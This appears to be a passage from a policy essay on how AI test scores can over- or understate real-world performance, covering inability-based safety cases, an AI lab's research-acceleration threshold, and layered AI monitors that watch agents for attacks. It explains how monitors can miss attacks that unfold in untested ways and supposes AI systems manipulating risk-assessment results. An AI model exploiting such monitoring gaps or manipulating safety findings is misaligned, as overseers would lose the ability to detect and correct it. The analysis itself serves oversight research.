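A test score can also be a lower bound on a model's ability without being a lower bound on what users will get. Suppose a model scores 60 in its developer's test, 80 after experts spend weeks tuning its harness, and 40 when ordinary customers use it. The test score is 20 points below what a determined attacker could achieve and 20 points above what customers would achieve. A safety team can reasonably treat the 60 as a minimum, but a buyer who does the same will get less than expected.

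An unreliable model can also be dangerous before it is very useful. Someone trying to break into a network can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed, provided the failures don't give them away, whereas a firm usually needs an agent to succeed nearly every time.

### Safety cases that rest on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen describe four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

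The simplest of these arguments is that a model is unable to cause the harm in question, and developers have relied on it heavily. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that "our models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of its thresholds. Anthropic says that an early case that the risk of sabotage is low may "rely heavily on capability limitations".

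If a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, such as hacking, and tests underestimated that ability, the developer loses its main reason for thinking the model safe. A model that is worse at hacking than its tests suggested is less of a threat. As long as developers argue from inability, they have good reason to worry mostly about upward surprises.

But the argument no longer holds once a model can do the dangerous thing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as critical, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in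 many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is safe on the grounds that it can't hack. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, instead describes a combination of aligned behaviour, isolated test environments, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring. If any of these works less well in use than it did in testing, the case for safety is weaker. Full safety cases of this kind don't exist yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

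Arguments that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous will remain useful for smaller models and for abilities that the leading models still lack. But for the most capable models, developers increasingly need to know how far their safeguards could fall short.

### Whether users correct shortfalls

Another argument for the emphasis is that safety researchers could do more good by looking for hidden abilities, because customers already discover shortfalls by using a model, and developers have a commercial reason to fix them. Complaints about Claude Code, for example, led Anthropic to restore the default amount of reasoning. Hidden abilities produce no such complaints, and the first person to find one may be an attacker.

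This works only when users can tell something is wrong, and the developers in METR's first trial didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. The people harmed may also not be the customers. A job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects didn't choose the program, can't switch to another and may never learn why the application failed.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst argue that policymakers, journalists and researchers too often assume that deployed AI works. People debate whether a system is fair or aligned with human values before anyone has established that it does its job. They sort failures into four groups: tasks that no system could do, engineering mistakes, failures that appear after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims by vendors. They propose addressing these failures through consumer protection and product liability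 law.

Most of its examples are older, single-purpose systems, so they are weak evidence about how often current language models fail. But the criticism applies to any policy that starts from what a model could do at its best. A regulator who looks only for dangerous abilities could approve a system that lacks them but also can't do the work people buy it for.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, partly because organisations are cautious where mistakes are costly. They describe a program that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than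 base policy on forecasts of superhuman AI.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models for consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of their errors. Reliability had improved only slightly, even though the models had become much more capable. The paper appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the strongest current agents.

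### Replies from researchers who study severe risks

The failures these critics document have already happened, whereas the worst outcomes safety frameworks address have not. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. OpenAI similarly argues that new kinds of severe harm may call for significant safeguards before anyone has suffered them. This is a good reason not to rely on incident records alone, although it doesn't show how likely the harms are.

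Slow adoption by hospitals and ordinary firms may also give little protection if AI companies use their own models to build better ones. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses evidence that this is happening at Anthropic. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if each speed-up leads to a further one, which nobody has established. But an AI company doesn't face most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor expect elsewhere.

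Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving at double their earlier rate (two years' progress in one), and it must be plausible that automated research is largely responsible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

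METR, which had access to the private version, judged that the public report understated the acceleration. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

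The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, which is far too small to measure confidently. It matters because a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy, and the company must then have an outside reviewer examine any significantly redacted risk report on the model. Only people with access to internal data could see the problem, so customer complaints could not have exposed it. The case therefore supports the argument that some underestimates stay hidden unless somebody looks for them.

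This case is weaker evidence that underestimates are harmful. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, and no known harm followed. The error also concerned the speed of a company's research, which isn't quite the same as a model exceeding its test scores. Outsiders can't easily check the judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

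### When the model is the safeguard

The cost argument reverses when a model's job is to prevent harm. Suppose a company uses a model to watch its agents for dangerous behaviour. If tests overestimate this monitor, attacks get through, at a cost of 100 units. If tests underestimate it, the company pays for some unnecessary human checks, at a cost of 2. With the same probabilities as before, the expected costs are:

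$$0.60 \times 100 = 60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.10 \times 2 = 0.2$$

The overestimate now accounts for 300 times as much expected loss as the underestimate. The same reasoning applies to a health chatbot. Someone who underrates it may see a doctor unnecessarily, but someone who overrates it may stay at home with a brain bleed.

OpenAI already depends on such monitors. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that OpenAI expanded after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.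 OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

In a system of this kind, every stage has to flag a real attack before a person sees it, so errors accumulate as they do in a long task. Suppose each of three stages flags 95% of the real attacks it receives in testing but only 85% in use. About 39% of attacks would then never reach staff, instead of the 14% expected from testing.

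OpenAI suggests testing monitors against people who pretend to be a misbehaving agent, or against a model trained to misbehave. These tests are demanding, but they will predict how well monitors work in deployment only if real misbehaviour looks similar. As with the safeguards that weakened in long chats, a monitor could do well in testing and still miss attacks that unfold in a way the testers didn't try. Missed attacks are likely to matter more over time, because OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

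Models may also help decide whether other models are safe, as in the argument from credible AI advisers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models judge safety research. On 92 pairs of research proposals, the best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 points, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

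These are low test scores, so they don't show a model doing worse in use than its tests predicted. A shortfall would occur if a company saw a model's excellent results in mathematics and coding, assumed it could also judge research, and let it choose which safety projects to pursue. Poor choices would be hard to notice, because nobody would see the results of the projects the model turned down.

Anthropic expects that AI systems might eventually do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments. Its policy calls for very high standards of evidence at that point, in case the systems have manipulated the results. Errors by an honest model with poor judgement could mislead the company just as badly, and a search for signs of manipulation would not reveal the errors.
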